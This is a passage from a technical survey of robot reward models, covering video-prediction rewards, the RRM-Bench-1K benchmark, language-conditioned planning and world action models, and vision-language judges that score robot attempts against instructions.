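Repeated movements cause a similar problem. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a hand reaches towards a drawer to open it, and later pulls back through the same position after putting something inside. The two frames look identical, but one is four steps from the end and the other is one step away, so the network predicts the average, 2.5, for both. Liu and colleagues suggest showing the network several recent frames at once, and say their method is currently weak on tasks with frequent back-and-forth motion.

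The reward also reflects things that merely coincide with progress on the task. If guests have usually left by the end of table-clearing videos, empty chairs will raise the score, as they can when the goal is given as a photograph.

### Rewards that don't count time

*Video prediction* can supply a reward without any assumption about order. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes VIPER, which trains a video model on expert recordings and rewards the robot when the next camera frame is one that the model considers likely:

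$$r_t = \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$. The method worked on 28 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot arms. It replaces the assumption that "later is better" with "typical is better", which is reasonable only if all the recorded behaviour is good.

VIPER can also fail when the recordings contain chance events, because the robot may prefer situations in which the model is least uncertain, even if they don't help with the task. At the dinner table, for example, it might hold its arm still in front of a motionless plate because that scene is very easy to predict.

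Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, reward the movement of objects instead. They selected clips of people doing a given task from Ego4D and Epic-Kitchens, tracked points on the relevant objects, and trained a network to predict where each point would go next. The robot earns a reward when objects move in the predicted direction:

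$$r_t = \sum_i \max\left( \frac{\hat{m}_i \cdot m_i}{\|\hat{m}_i\|\,\|m_i\|},\; 0 \right)$$

For each point $i$, $\hat{m}_i$ is the predicted movement and $m_i$ is the actual movement. The fraction is 1 if they have the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. The formula replaces negative values with 0.

A pause does less damage here because it affects only the prediction for that moment, whereas in a method that counts frames it lowers the value of every frame before it. The network still receives one piece of information about time, the fraction of the task's duration that has passed.

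A real arm began with a policy trained on ten demonstrations, then practised for 100 attempts, or a little over an hour:

| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23% | 77% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 22% | 57% |

Practice with VIP made the robot worse on every task, though the figures after practice are averages over three training runs that varied widely. In one attempt at the microwave, the gripper missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP gave this some reward because it resembled the demonstrations, while the motion reward gave none because the microwave door hadn't moved. In one cloth-folding run with VIP, the robot learned to ignore the cloth and move its gripper straight to where it would be at the end of the task.

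Verghese and Atkeson call the predicted movements the demonstrators' preferences, but these movements show how objects usually move, and the formula leaves out much that people care about. Because it compares only directions, the robot gets the same reward per step for slamming a glass down as for lowering it gently. And because negative values become 0, the robot is penalized no more for moving a plate the wrong way than for leaving it where it is.

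### RRM-Bench-1K: a test with real failures

Until recently, researchers mostly tested such rewards on recordings of successful attempts, in which progress increases with time. In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues published *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, which introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark built to separate progress from elapsed time. Its 1,117 videos show five kinds of real robot attempting 52 tasks under the control of learned policies, so the drops, retries and half-finished jobs in them occurred naturally.

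Annotators marked when each condition in the task's instruction became true and when it stopped being true. A program turned these marks into a score over time, which falls when the robot undoes something. Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, each separate real success from something that usually accompanies it:

- **Action–Effect** includes motion without its result, such as a robot that goes through the motions of watering a plant but doesn't water it.
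- **Semantic/Ordered Constraint** includes competent handling of the wrong object, in the wrong order or to the wrong place, such as a product dropped into the wrong basket.
- **Persistence/Reversal** includes results that the robot later undoes, such as books on a shelf that it then knocks over.
- **Visibility** shows executions from cameras that miss part or all of the evidence, mostly alongside a camera that shows enough.

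The researchers tested 27 evaluators, their term for systems that score robot behaviour. Nineteen were specialised models, seven were general-purpose AI models that accept images, and one chose between fixed answers. VIP, Rank2Reward and TimeRewarder were not among them. Some of the 27 learned from timestamps, but others learned from human grades or recorded failures, or had no training in scoring robot behaviour, so the results don't isolate the effect of training on timestamps.

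The usual test of a progress score is value-order correlation, which measures how closely the score follows elapsed time in successful videos. Liang and colleagues also tested a clock that ignores the video and outputs only the fraction of time elapsed. It scored a perfect 1.000, higher than all the real evaluators. A high result on this test is therefore no evidence that a model responds to what happens in the video.

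They also checked whether evaluators noticed when progress was lost. Among the 17,381 one-second steps in which the true score changed, it fell in 1,702. The measure, falling F1, combines the share of these falls that an evaluator catches with the share of its reported falls that are real, and 1 would be perfect. The table also shows how well each evaluator's final scores ranked different attempts at the same task, where 0 means no agreement with the true ranking and 1 is the maximum:

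| Evaluator | What it learned from | Frame order | Final ranking | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Nothing | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | Human grades and altered demonstrations | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | Time, outcomes and comparisons | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RynnValue-4B | Timestamps | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.235 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | Robot video with annotated failures and recoveries | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
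| Flora-Rewarder-27B | Human and model labels | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole series of frames | General training | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

RoboReward-4B's scores closely track elapsed time, but it detected only 4.4% of the falls in progress. Its 1-to-5 scale is too coarse to register most changes, and its score stayed the same on 73% of the steps. Most specialised models had the opposite fault of reporting falls that hadn't happened, and the median one did so on a quarter of the steps where the robot was making progress. GPT-6.1 Sol was usually right when it reported a fall, but it missed three quarters of the actual falls. When the researchers showed it two frames at a time, it detected more falls but also raised more false alarms.

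Within each series of models, the larger version performed about the same as the smaller one. A predictor that always answers "progress" beat half of the specialised models tested on single-camera video, on a measure that gives rises and falls equal weight.

#### Which failures get through

The general-purpose models spotted drops most easily and found wrong destinations much harder. When shown the whole series of frames, they caught at most 6% of the 54 falls that followed an object being put in the wrong place. Specialised models did better, but none caught more than half. In the example with the wrong basket, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to complete. Grasping, carrying and releasing all look like progress, and only a check against the instruction reveals the mistake.

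Failed attempts in the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites also sometimes ended with a high score. Liang and colleagues measured what share of 34 failed attempts matched or beat the median final score of completed attempts at the same task. It was 3% for Flora-Rewarder and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for another model, VLAC-8B.

Evaluators did somewhat better when a robot undid something it had achieved. Robometer detected 55% of these setbacks, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none, though there were only 66 setbacks, from seven executions. In one execution, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Scores from five of the nine evaluators plotted fell to nearly zero, but two evaluators ended with higher scores than before the accident.

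None of the 27 evaluators could report that the evidence was missing. In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. When asked to compare pairs of frames from these videos, six of the seven general-purpose models labeled 55% to 99% of the steps as progress. The prompt required them to choose between progress and regress, so the question is partly at fault. But a robot that used such a score as its reward would have the same problem, because it would receive a number even when its own arm blocked the view of the plate.

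More cameras help if the model has a separate input for each. Five specialised models of this kind did better with a poor main view plus two other cameras than with one good view.

#### Judging whole recordings

The strongest evaluators are much better at comparing finished attempts. In tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Of the executions in the top tenth by Robometer's final score, all were full successes, compared with 47% for a random selection. RoboReward's figure was 93%, even though it was the worst specialised model at noticing falls.

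An engineer could therefore use some of these models today to choose good recordings for training. Using one as a step-by-step reward is riskier, because training then pushes the robot toward any behavior the model scores too highly, and the robot could easily learn to use the wrong basket.

### Repairs

Most fixes add examples of things going wrong. The easiest way to get them is to play successful videos backwards, as TimeRewarder does with pairs of frames and a method called ReWiND does with clips. But Liang and colleagues point out that real setbacks happen forwards in time. A table-clearing video in reverse shows someone laying the table with dirty plates. A model can learn from it that plates shouldn't return to the table, but the video contains no example of a plate breaking.

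World Value Models, another method in their survey, also repeats frames so that the model can learn to keep the score level when nothing happens. This works better for a frozen picture than for a real pause, when the host walks around with a phone and the dishes stay where they are.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines reversed clips with a confidence check. Its model compares the robot's last few frames with every part of one successful video and finds the best match. The robot earns 1 point if the match is strong enough and is further along in the video than any earlier match. Otherwise it earns nothing. The researchers compared a successful and a failed attempt at folding a cloth, counting only new highs in each model's progress estimate. The failed attempt earned 50% as much as the successful one under RARM, compared with 82% under VIP and 97% under GVL, which uses a general-purpose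 model to judge shuffled frames. Without the confidence check, RARM gave the failed attempt nearly twice as much as the successful one.

RARM's progress estimate can never go down, so a robot that folds a cloth and then unfolds it keeps all the credit it received for folding. Yang and colleagues chose this design because failures in their experiments usually appeared as a weak match, and seldom as a reliable match to an earlier stage.

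People can also label the setbacks. In a method called ReTVL, annotators mark the moments when someone tries again, and the model learns that the failed try was not progress. These labels cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed and corrected on camera. If the host puts a clean plate in the dishwasher and never notices, annotators have no retry to mark.

Simulators can produce failures in any quantity, with exact labels, but a model may learn to recognise the simulator's look and physics. Recordings of real failures avoid this problem, and the RoboMIND collection has about 5,000, labelled with their causes. VLAC-Cut, which was trained on real setbacks and recoveries, had the best falling F1 of any specialised model using one camera. It still missed most of the lost achievements and gave half of the 34 failed attempts a score high enough to count as success. Liang and colleagues suggest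 labelling failures by cause, with separate labels for broken constraints that the motion doesn't reveal.

Even perfect labels of this kind would be based only on the instruction. RRM-Bench-1K counts a condition only if the task requires it, so under an instruction to clear the table, taking the plate of a guest who is still eating would earn credit.

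## Can language tell a video-trained system what to do?

Language can easily express an instruction like "clear the table, but leave the candle", which would be hard to convey in a photograph. Words can also express a condition, such as "once everyone has finished", or a way of acting, such as "quietly". Suppose the owner says only "clear the table", and a half-full glass of wine stands among the plates. A system that learned from video must first connect the words to its camera images, then decide what to do about the glass, which the owner didn't mention.

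### How words get attached to video

The easiest way to link language to video is with captions. Researchers collect videos with descriptive text, such as titles or transcripts of the narration, and train a model to match the two or to predict one from the other. The text covers only what someone chose to mention, so "Woman clears table" fits a clip whether or not she first checked that nobody wanted the wine. Captions can also teach the wrong association. *InstrAct* (2026) cites work by Hendricks and Nematzadeh, who found that image-text models tend to recognise verbs from the objects present. Such a model might connect "clear" with plates near a sink rather than with taking them away.

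Another method connects a trained video encoder to a language model, as Assran and colleagues did with V-JEPA 2. A small network converts the encoder's vectors into the same form as the language model's word inputs, and the combined system learns to describe videos by training on clips paired with questions and answers. It can also draw on much of what people have written about glasses, guests and manners, because the language model was trained on text. This training still doesn't connect any words to the system's own movements.

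To teach a system to follow instructions, researchers attach instructions to recordings that include actions. *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an agent that follows instructions in video games, describes two ways to do this. In the first, people play freely and later describe what they did, so the description may leave out what they were trying to do. Someone who moved a glass to make room for dessert might write "put the glass in the sink". In the second, one person gives live instructions while another plays, so the recording shows how the player interpreted the instructions, including anything the player did without being told.

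*SWAM* (2026) warns that training a model to act may weaken the link between language and video that it learned in pretraining. Its own model, trained with a method meant to preserve this link, succeeded in 40% of trials on three real-world tasks, compared with 23% for the best competing model.

### Planning in sentences

*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) keeps LeCun's idea of predicting a summary of the future, but the summary is English text. Meta's Vision Language World Model (VLWM) watches a video of the scene so far and writes a series of actions, each followed by its effect on the world. For example, preheating a skillet changes it from cold to hot and makes it ready for the eggs.

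Other models wrote most of the text that VLWM learned from:

1. A program divides each video into nested segments with similar content.
2. A captioning model describes the segments, leaving out those under five seconds. About 180,000 videos, which would take 800 days to watch, produced 21 million captions.
3. A large language model, Llama 4 Maverick, turns the captions into a goal, an interpretation of that goal, and a list of steps with their effects.
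4. The same model criticises its draft and rewrites it, twice.
5. VLWM learns to predict the finished text from the earlier part of the video.

Human judgement enters here through the language model and the researchers' instructions to it. In one draft, Llama removed the step of displaying a curry in a bowl as presentational and not advancing the task, though some hosts would count presentation as part of the task.

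VLWM can write a single plan and stop there, but it then copies the habits of the people on video, including bad ones. In a slower mode it considers several plans, predicts their effects and passes them to a critic, which gives each plan a cost. This critic is a language model with a billion parameters, and it learns from pairs of plans. A plan should cost less with its real next step than without it, and more with a step from some unrelated task. A plan in the right order should cost less than the same plan shuffled. For each pair, training shrinks

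$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + C_{\text{better}} - C_{\text{worse}}\right)^2 + 0.01\left(C_{\text{better}}^2 + C_{\text{worse}}^2\right)$$

The first term reaches zero once the worse plan costs at least 1 more than the better one, and the second keeps all costs from growing large. From these pairs, the critic learns whether steps belong to a task and come in a sensible order, though Chen and colleagues call the cost a semantic distance from the goal. They also added data from chatbot training, treating the preferred answer to a question as the better plan, so preferences about chatbot answers affect the cost too.

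This training probably favours taking the wine away. Carrying a glass to the sink is a natural next step in a video of table-clearing, and a plan that leaves it out resembles an unfinished one. The interpretation of the goal could prevent this if the language model expanded "clear the table" into "everything people have finished with is in the kitchen". Chen and colleagues tested how often the critic could identify the point where a plan was complete and irrelevant steps began. Its accuracy was 96.9% with all the text, 88.1% without the descriptions of effects, and 96.3% without the interpretations. The interpretations therefore made little difference, but recognising irrelevant steps requires little interpretation of the goal, so a goal with exceptions would be a better test.

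On tutorials from the COIN collection, VLWM predicted all of the next three steps correctly 27.9% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the best earlier system. Five people also compared 550 pairs of plans. Their choices gave VLWM with its critic a rating of 1261 on the Elo scale used in chess, ahead of Llama 4 Maverick at 1099. The paper reports that the critic raised the rating by 27%, but this is relative to a version set to pick the plan the critic scored worst, so the gain over an ordinary first draft is probably smaller.

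Plans annotated from the videos scored only 952. Some of these annotations were poor, but the result suggests that what people did on camera isn't always the plan people would choose.

### Generating a video of the task

A sentence such as "move the glass to the sink" doesn't specify how to hold the glass. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces UniPi, a system that uses a video as the plan. Given a camera image and an instruction, UniPi generates a video of a robot following the instruction. A second, small network then predicts which movements would turn each frame into the next. UniPi needs no reward function, because the text alone specifies the task. In a simulated world of coloured blocks, it completed 60% of unfamiliar instructions to place a block somewhere and 46% of those about relations such as "left of". The other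 methods tested completed at most 14% and 10%, respectively.

By 2026 researchers were combining the two steps in world action models, which predict video and movements together. For DreamZero, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started with a video generator of 14 billion parameters and trained it further on about 500 hours of people steering a two-armed robot through homes, restaurants and offices. They describe its task as a product of two factors:

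$$\pi(o', a \mid o, c, q) = \underbrace{\pi(o' \mid o, c, q)}_{\text{predict the video}} \;\; \underbrace{\pi(a \mid o, o', q)}_{\text{infer the movements}}$$

Here $o$ is the video so far, $o'$ the coming frames, $a$ the movements, $c$ the instruction and $q$ the position of the robot's joints. The instruction appears only in the first factor, so in this description it affects the movements only by changing the predicted video. A single network computes both factors, so the instruction could also affect the movements directly. But Ye and colleagues found that most failures came from errors in the generated video, which the robot then followed closely.

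DreamZero completed 62% of the work on familiar kinds of task in unfamiliar surroundings, compared with 27% for the best vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps images and words directly to movements. On tasks absent from its robot training, such as untying shoelaces, DreamZero completed 40%, compared with 16% for the VLA.

A video generator has learned which scenes tend to follow a given picture and instruction. When the owner doesn't state a preference, the generated video therefore tends to show what usually happens in similar footage. If people on video usually remove every glass when they clear a table, the generated video will probably show the robot doing the same. The footage may also show the job done badly. Waiters in a hurry tip leftover wine onto the top plate and pick up several glasses with their fingers inside the rims, and a video of this is just as realistic as one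 of careful work.

Ye and colleagues gave DreamZero extra training on tasks that included clearing a table. In 40 hours of recordings, people put rubbish in one bin and dishware in another. The test score was the number of items cleared, so a robot that left a bowl for someone who was still eating would have lost points.

While UniPi generates a video, a second function can steer the result towards some states and away from others. Someone has to supply that function, though, and it would need to recognise a glass that a guest still wants.

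### When habit outweighs the words

The owner could simply add "but leave the glass". Whether this works depends on how much the words count against what usually happens. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, split the probability of an action $a$, given the picture $o$ and the instruction $l$, into two parts:

$$P(a \mid o, l) \;\propto\; P(a \mid o)\; P(l \mid a, o)$$

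The probability that the model takes an action depends on how likely the action is from the picture alone and how well the instruction fits it. Suppose that in similar scenes, people take the glass 95% of the time and leave it otherwise. If the model treats "leave the glass" as fitting 100 times better with leaving the glass than with taking it, the probability that it leaves the glass is 84%. If the instruction fits only 4 times better, the probability is 17%.

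Current robots often behave like the second model. When Fang and colleagues removed the instructions from a standard set of simulated tasks, two of the three VLAs they tested still succeeded 69% and 52% of the time, compared with 97% for both with instructions. The picture alone was often enough to identify the task. *LangForce* (2026) likewise reports a 44.6% success rate on 24 tasks for a policy trained without instructions and 47.8% for one trained with them. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

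Fang and colleagues built a harder test, LIBERO-CF, which gives robots new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. The best VLA they tested followed the new instruction 13% of the time and instead did the task it had learned in that scene 61% of the time. When the researchers removed the object used in the learned task, average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%.

World action models have the same problem, as Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, found with three of them on this test:

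| Model | Did the instructed task | Did the learned task instead | Did the instructed task after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% | 60.5% | 74.6% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% | 48.1% | 29.8% |
| OpenWAM | 5.1% | 80.9% | 65.1% |

They also trained three models to make a real robot press a red button with green and blue buttons beside it. When told to press green or blue, two of the models failed in all ten trials and the third succeeded in four. This is an example of goal misgeneralization. The recordings and instructions were correct, but "press the red button" and "do what people do at this table" required the same movements in every training example.

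*Language2Drive* (2026) suggests the same cause for failures in self-driving systems. If each scene comes with one expert route and one instruction describing it, a system can imitate the route without using the instruction.

The models in Ji and colleagues' study did encode the instruction. In OpenWAM's internal vectors, the part that changed with the instruction had a length of 3.4, while the part that stayed the same, which includes the influence of habit, had a length of 26.1. Multiplying the part that changed by 32, with no retraining, raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53%.

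The repair in the table strengthens the same signal through training. The model is given pictures from existing recordings with alternative instructions, and learns to mark which object or place each instruction refers to. This needs no new robot recordings, but someone or something has to outline the right target in each picture. After this training, all three models pressed the right button every time. However, the training made LingBot-VA worse at grasping objects in another simulated test, and OpenWAM's success fell to about 50% in scenes for which it had received no such labels. The labels cover only which object to act on, so they would help a robot tell the glass from the plate but not teach it to carry the glass upright.

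#### Words tied to the wrong thing

Some systems respond to words but connect them to the wrong feature. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested policies on scenes that recombined familiar positions and colours. One VLA, GR00T N1.6, chose correctly every time when the instruction named a position, but only 5% of the time when it named a colour. Guessing would give 50%. The model had apparently learned to treat "red" as a signal to move down, because the red object had been at the bottom in training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a similar shortcut, in which an instruction triggers a familiar movement even if the object is somewhere else.

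The error can appear in the generated video as well. *SG-WAM* (2026) gave an ordinary world action model an unfamiliar instruction to put a bottle in a microwave, and the model generated a video of the bottle going onto the stove. The paper attributes this to the model drifting towards the most noticeable object when the wording is unfamiliar. At dinner, the instruction "leave the one by the candle" could fail the same way if a brightly coloured jug stood nearby.

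More varied labels help with both kinds of failure. *CAST* (2025) adds several instructions and matching actions to the same scene, so that the image alone no longer determines the task. In manipulation tests with distracting objects, this doubled the success rate of a policy that had wavered between plausible actions.

### Tasks set by a language model

A language model can also choose the tasks. In one SIMA 2 experiment, versions of Google's Gemini model propose a task, attempt it and judge the attempt. The setting comes from Genie 3, a world model that generates a scene from a description or picture and updates it as the agent moves. Training repeats a cycle:

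1. The task setter looks at the scene and proposes something achievable, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop.
2. The agent tries to do it, using keyboard and mouse commands.
3. A judge watches the recording and gives it a score from 0 to 100 under a written rubric, with 50 or more counting as success.
4. The agent trains on its scored attempts.

The agent is a small Gemini model that had already trained on people's gameplay, including their key presses, so it didn't learn from passive video. Two Gemini models without such training succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of the game tasks, so a good command of language wasn't enough for them to act on instructions.

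People influence the cycle mainly through two texts, the task setter's prompt and the rubric. The prompt determines which skills are worth practising. The researchers adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of recordings, using only a small set of them.

After practising in generated city scenes, the agent improved on nearly all of the tasks there, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. These scores come from the same kind of judge that supplied the training signal, so they can't show whether people would see the same improvement. A separate experiment in the survival game ASKA gives better evidence. After similar training there, an agent taking instructions from people got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

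The Genie 3 tasks mostly involved finding the way to something, which rarely brings people's wishes into conflict. Tasks in a dining room would be harder. The rubric rewards directness, defined as avoiding unnecessary actions, so an agent that paused to see whether a guest was coming back for their wine might lose points unless the rubric included such checks.

### Correcting what the model believes

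An owner may want to correct a robot's expectations without changing its goal. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes world models that people can adjust by describing how the world works. If someone tells a robot that the floor is slippery, it should handle every object in the room more carefully, because all its plans depend on the same predictions. If the robot had a separate policy for each task, people would have to adapt each one.

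The researchers tested this in a game on a 10-by-10 grid, where the player fetches a message and delivers it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. A short manual describes the characters, for example "The ferry which is approaching you is a deadly adversary". In the hardest test, both the combination of characters and some of their roles or movements were new. When a model without the manual predicted that points would be won or lost, it was right 15% of the time. A standard Transformer with the manual reached 50%. The researchers' own design, which first finds the sentence about each character and then extracts its role and movement, reached 70%. Agents that practised only in a simulation of the game generated by this last model scored three to four times as much in the real game as agents that used the model without text.

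The agent could also show a person its predicted plan before acting, so that the person could correct the world model in words. The experiments used the game's manuals in place of a person. The authors acknowledge that grid worlds severely under-represent the real world.

"There's still wine in it" would correct a prediction about what happens when the gripper tilts the glass, but it would prevent a spill only if the objective already penalized spills. This problem didn't arise in the game because the world model predicted points as well as movements, and "deadly adversary" gave information about both. "Anna is coming back for her wine" is also a fact about the world, but it changes what the robot should do only if the objective gives some weight to what Anna wants.

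### What the owner didn't say

People leave most of their preferences out of an instruction because they expect the listener to fill them in. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that current models fill these gaps with generic assumptions rather than evidence about the person they are serving. For example, a model might assume that half-full glasses should stay on the table until the guests have left. This would suit many homes, but not one where the owner wants everything off the table before the cat jumps up.

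Language models are fairly good at supplying missing steps. In VLWM's training data, the interpretation of the goal "cook tomato and eggs" adds that the eggs should be whisked thoroughly and the mixture seasoned. But *ConceptBot* (2025) found that SayCan, an earlier planner in which a language model chooses among a robot's skills, interpreted clear requests correctly but often gave minimal or incomplete responses when the request was only implied.

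There is less evidence that they supply unstated constraints, such as leaving a guest's wine alone. The people who compared VLWM's plans judged each plan as a whole, and none of the robot tests above measured whether a robot respected a wish that the instruction omitted. The closest test is Xu and colleagues' benchmark of 290 preferences about how to perform an action, where to put things and in what order to work. An agent sees a few unlabelled demonstrations and has to infer which preference applies to a new, incomplete instruction. Agents that first put the preference into words could apply it in unfamiliar scenes, while agents that imitated the demonstrations directly remained limited to the rooms they had seen. Inferring the preference was harder than producing the actions.

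Leaving a constraint out can have physical consequences. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot arm carries a knife through a kitchen with a cat and a stove. When the initial reward didn't properly specify the preference about the cat, a standard way of learning from comparisons between movements still brought the knife much closer to the cat, while comparisons aimed at the missing preference kept the knife away from both the cat and the stove.

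The robot at the dinner table could also ask about the wine, and SIMA 2 can ask such questions when a request is ambiguous. But a system has to detect the ambiguity before it can ask, and a model trained on videos of hundreds of tables being cleared of everything but the cloth may fail to detect any ambiguity in "clear the table".

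## Can a model that judges video against an instruction serve as the objective?

A second model, called a visual reward model or judge, can also take an instruction such as "clear the table" and score how well a video of the robot's actions matches it. The owner then doesn't need to write a cost function, take a goal photograph or record demonstrations, and one judge can score many tasks. Robots trained to maximize these scores have improved quickly at real tasks. In some cases, they have also learned to handle the wrong object more often as their success rate rose, because the judge gave both outcomes high scores.

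### From similarity scores to trained judges

The first judges of this kind were models that already matched pictures with text. CLIP, for example, turns an image and a caption into vectors, and its training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this closeness as the reward:

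$$R(s) = \frac{T(l) \cdot I(s)}{\|T(l)\|\,\|I(s)\|}$$

Here $s$ is the current image, $l$ is the instruction, and $T$ and $I$ are CLIP's text and image encoders. The reward is highest when the vectors they produce point in the same direction.

A simulated humanoid reliably learned five of eight poses from one-sentence instructions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The five included kneeling and the splits, which were among the poses that required the largest public version of CLIP. The humanoid put its hands on its hips in 64% of trials and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. In another test, an agent learned to drive a car up a hill only after the researchers redrew the scene with realistic textures. They attribute such failures to CLIP's weak spatial reasoning and to images unlike those it was trained on.

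CLIP scores one picture at a time, so its score doesn't reflect how the robot reached that state. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores video of the whole attempt instead. Its encoder was trained on HowTo100M, a collection of narrated tutorials that also supplies part of V-JEPA 2's training video, and not on any robot footage. At the end of each attempt, the robot receives one score, the dot product $z^d \cdot z^v$, where $z^d$ encodes a description or a demonstration video and $z^v$ encodes the video of the attempt. Simulated arms learned to complete three tasks from phrases such as "robot closing green drawer".

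These scores measure how closely a video resembles the instruction, so a nearly finished job can score about as well as a finished one. For example, a video of a robot clearing every plate but one probably looks very much like "clearing the table".

### What the newer judges learn from

Researchers build newer judges by taking a general-purpose model that accepts images and text and training it further to score robots' attempts at tasks. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains two such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each takes an instruction and a video of the whole attempt, and grades the attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (all requirements met).

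Public robot recordings mostly show successes, and a judge trained only on those could learn to award a 5 every time. Lee and colleagues therefore made examples of failure from these recordings by cutting videos short and by pairing complete videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets partial credit under "place pepper in the shelf" and none under "clean the pot on the stove". Other AI models wrote the new instructions and filtered out doubtful examples. Without these examples, the smaller judge's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

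People's judgement enters through the grading rubric and RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run robot policies and score the results. People also checked every test example. But the rubric covers only the final state, so, like a goal photograph, it leaves out how the robot got there.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a judge with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings of robots and people. It accepts either one video or two. For one video, it estimates at each frame how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. For two, it also predicts which attempt carries out the instruction better. The labels come from a few simple rules:

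- In a successful recording, progress rises evenly from 0 to 1, as in the methods that rely on the order of frames.
- A successful attempt is better than a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video paired with the instruction for another task has a progress of 0.
- When a program plays part of a video backwards, progress falls.

The paper calls the comparison between two videos a preference, but a program generates these labels from facts already attached to the recordings, so no person has to say which video they like better. The comparisons still help the judge rank attempts. On unfamiliar scenes, its agreement with the correct ranking (1 is perfect) rose from 0.31 with progress labels alone to 0.54 with comparisons, and to 0.64 when the training data included real failures.

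### Choosing between attempts, or training on the score

Engineers can use a judge to choose between attempts or to change the policy that produces them. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, describe both uses. In simplified form, with $R(\tau, c)$ as the judge's score for attempt $\tau$ under instruction $c$, choosing means

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K} R(\tau_i, c)$$

and training means

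$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\phi}\left[R(\tau, c)\right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy $\pi_\phi$.

Using the judge to choose among $K$ attempts does not change the policy. The judge can only pick from those attempts, and it only has to rank them correctly. If the attempts are finished, a person can also check the winner before anyone uses it. If a robot is choosing between plans it has not yet carried out, the judge has to score predicted video, so errors in the world model matter too. Training the policy on the judge's scores demands more of the judge, because the policy changes and can move into behaviour on which nobody has tested the judge. After training, the policy acts without the judge.

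Robometer has worked well for choosing training data. Its developers used it to pick 100 relevant clips from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot, then trained a policy on them. The policy succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as one trained on clips chosen by the best competing method.

Training on a judge's score can also work. Lee and colleagues improved a real arm's policy with three sources of reward, and measured success over 20 trials per task:

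| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person's verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In a different laboratory, Robometer raised a robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice, while RoboReward raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, so practice reinforced the mistake.

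Lee and colleagues also found in simulation that more accurate judges produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that a judge's accuracy on stored recordings is a good guide to its usefulness in training. That conclusion holds only if the recordings test the distinctions that training will exploit.

### Agreement with people's rankings

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested how well judges agree with people, using real robot attempts from RoboArena. Evaluators had scored each attempt from 0 to 100. For every pair of attempts with different scores, the researchers checked whether the judge ranked the two in the same order as the evaluators, so guessing would agree on half the pairs.

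The study compared three judges. ReWiND learns from successful recordings and altered versions of them, GVL uses a general-purpose model (here GPT-5) to score the frames, and Robo-Dopamine is a general-purpose model further trained on progress labels. On picking up and placing objects, the three agreed with people on 72% to 77% of the pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s on turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

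Their examples suggest why the harder tasks are more difficult to judge. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three judges kept giving high scores because the lid was still approaching the table. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate, but scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. An evaluator penalises the collision and the spill, but each takes up only a few frames of a video that otherwise looks like progress.

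Tian, Wu and Bajcsy blame the training data, which contains too little bad behaviour. Text with bad reasoning or rude language is plentiful and easy to produce, but a robot has to drop a real plate to generate a video of a dropped plate. Laboratories also discard failures, because they usually train policies to imitate successes.

To test this explanation, they added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, without retraining it:

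| What the prompt added | Effect on agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of typical failures | Little or none |
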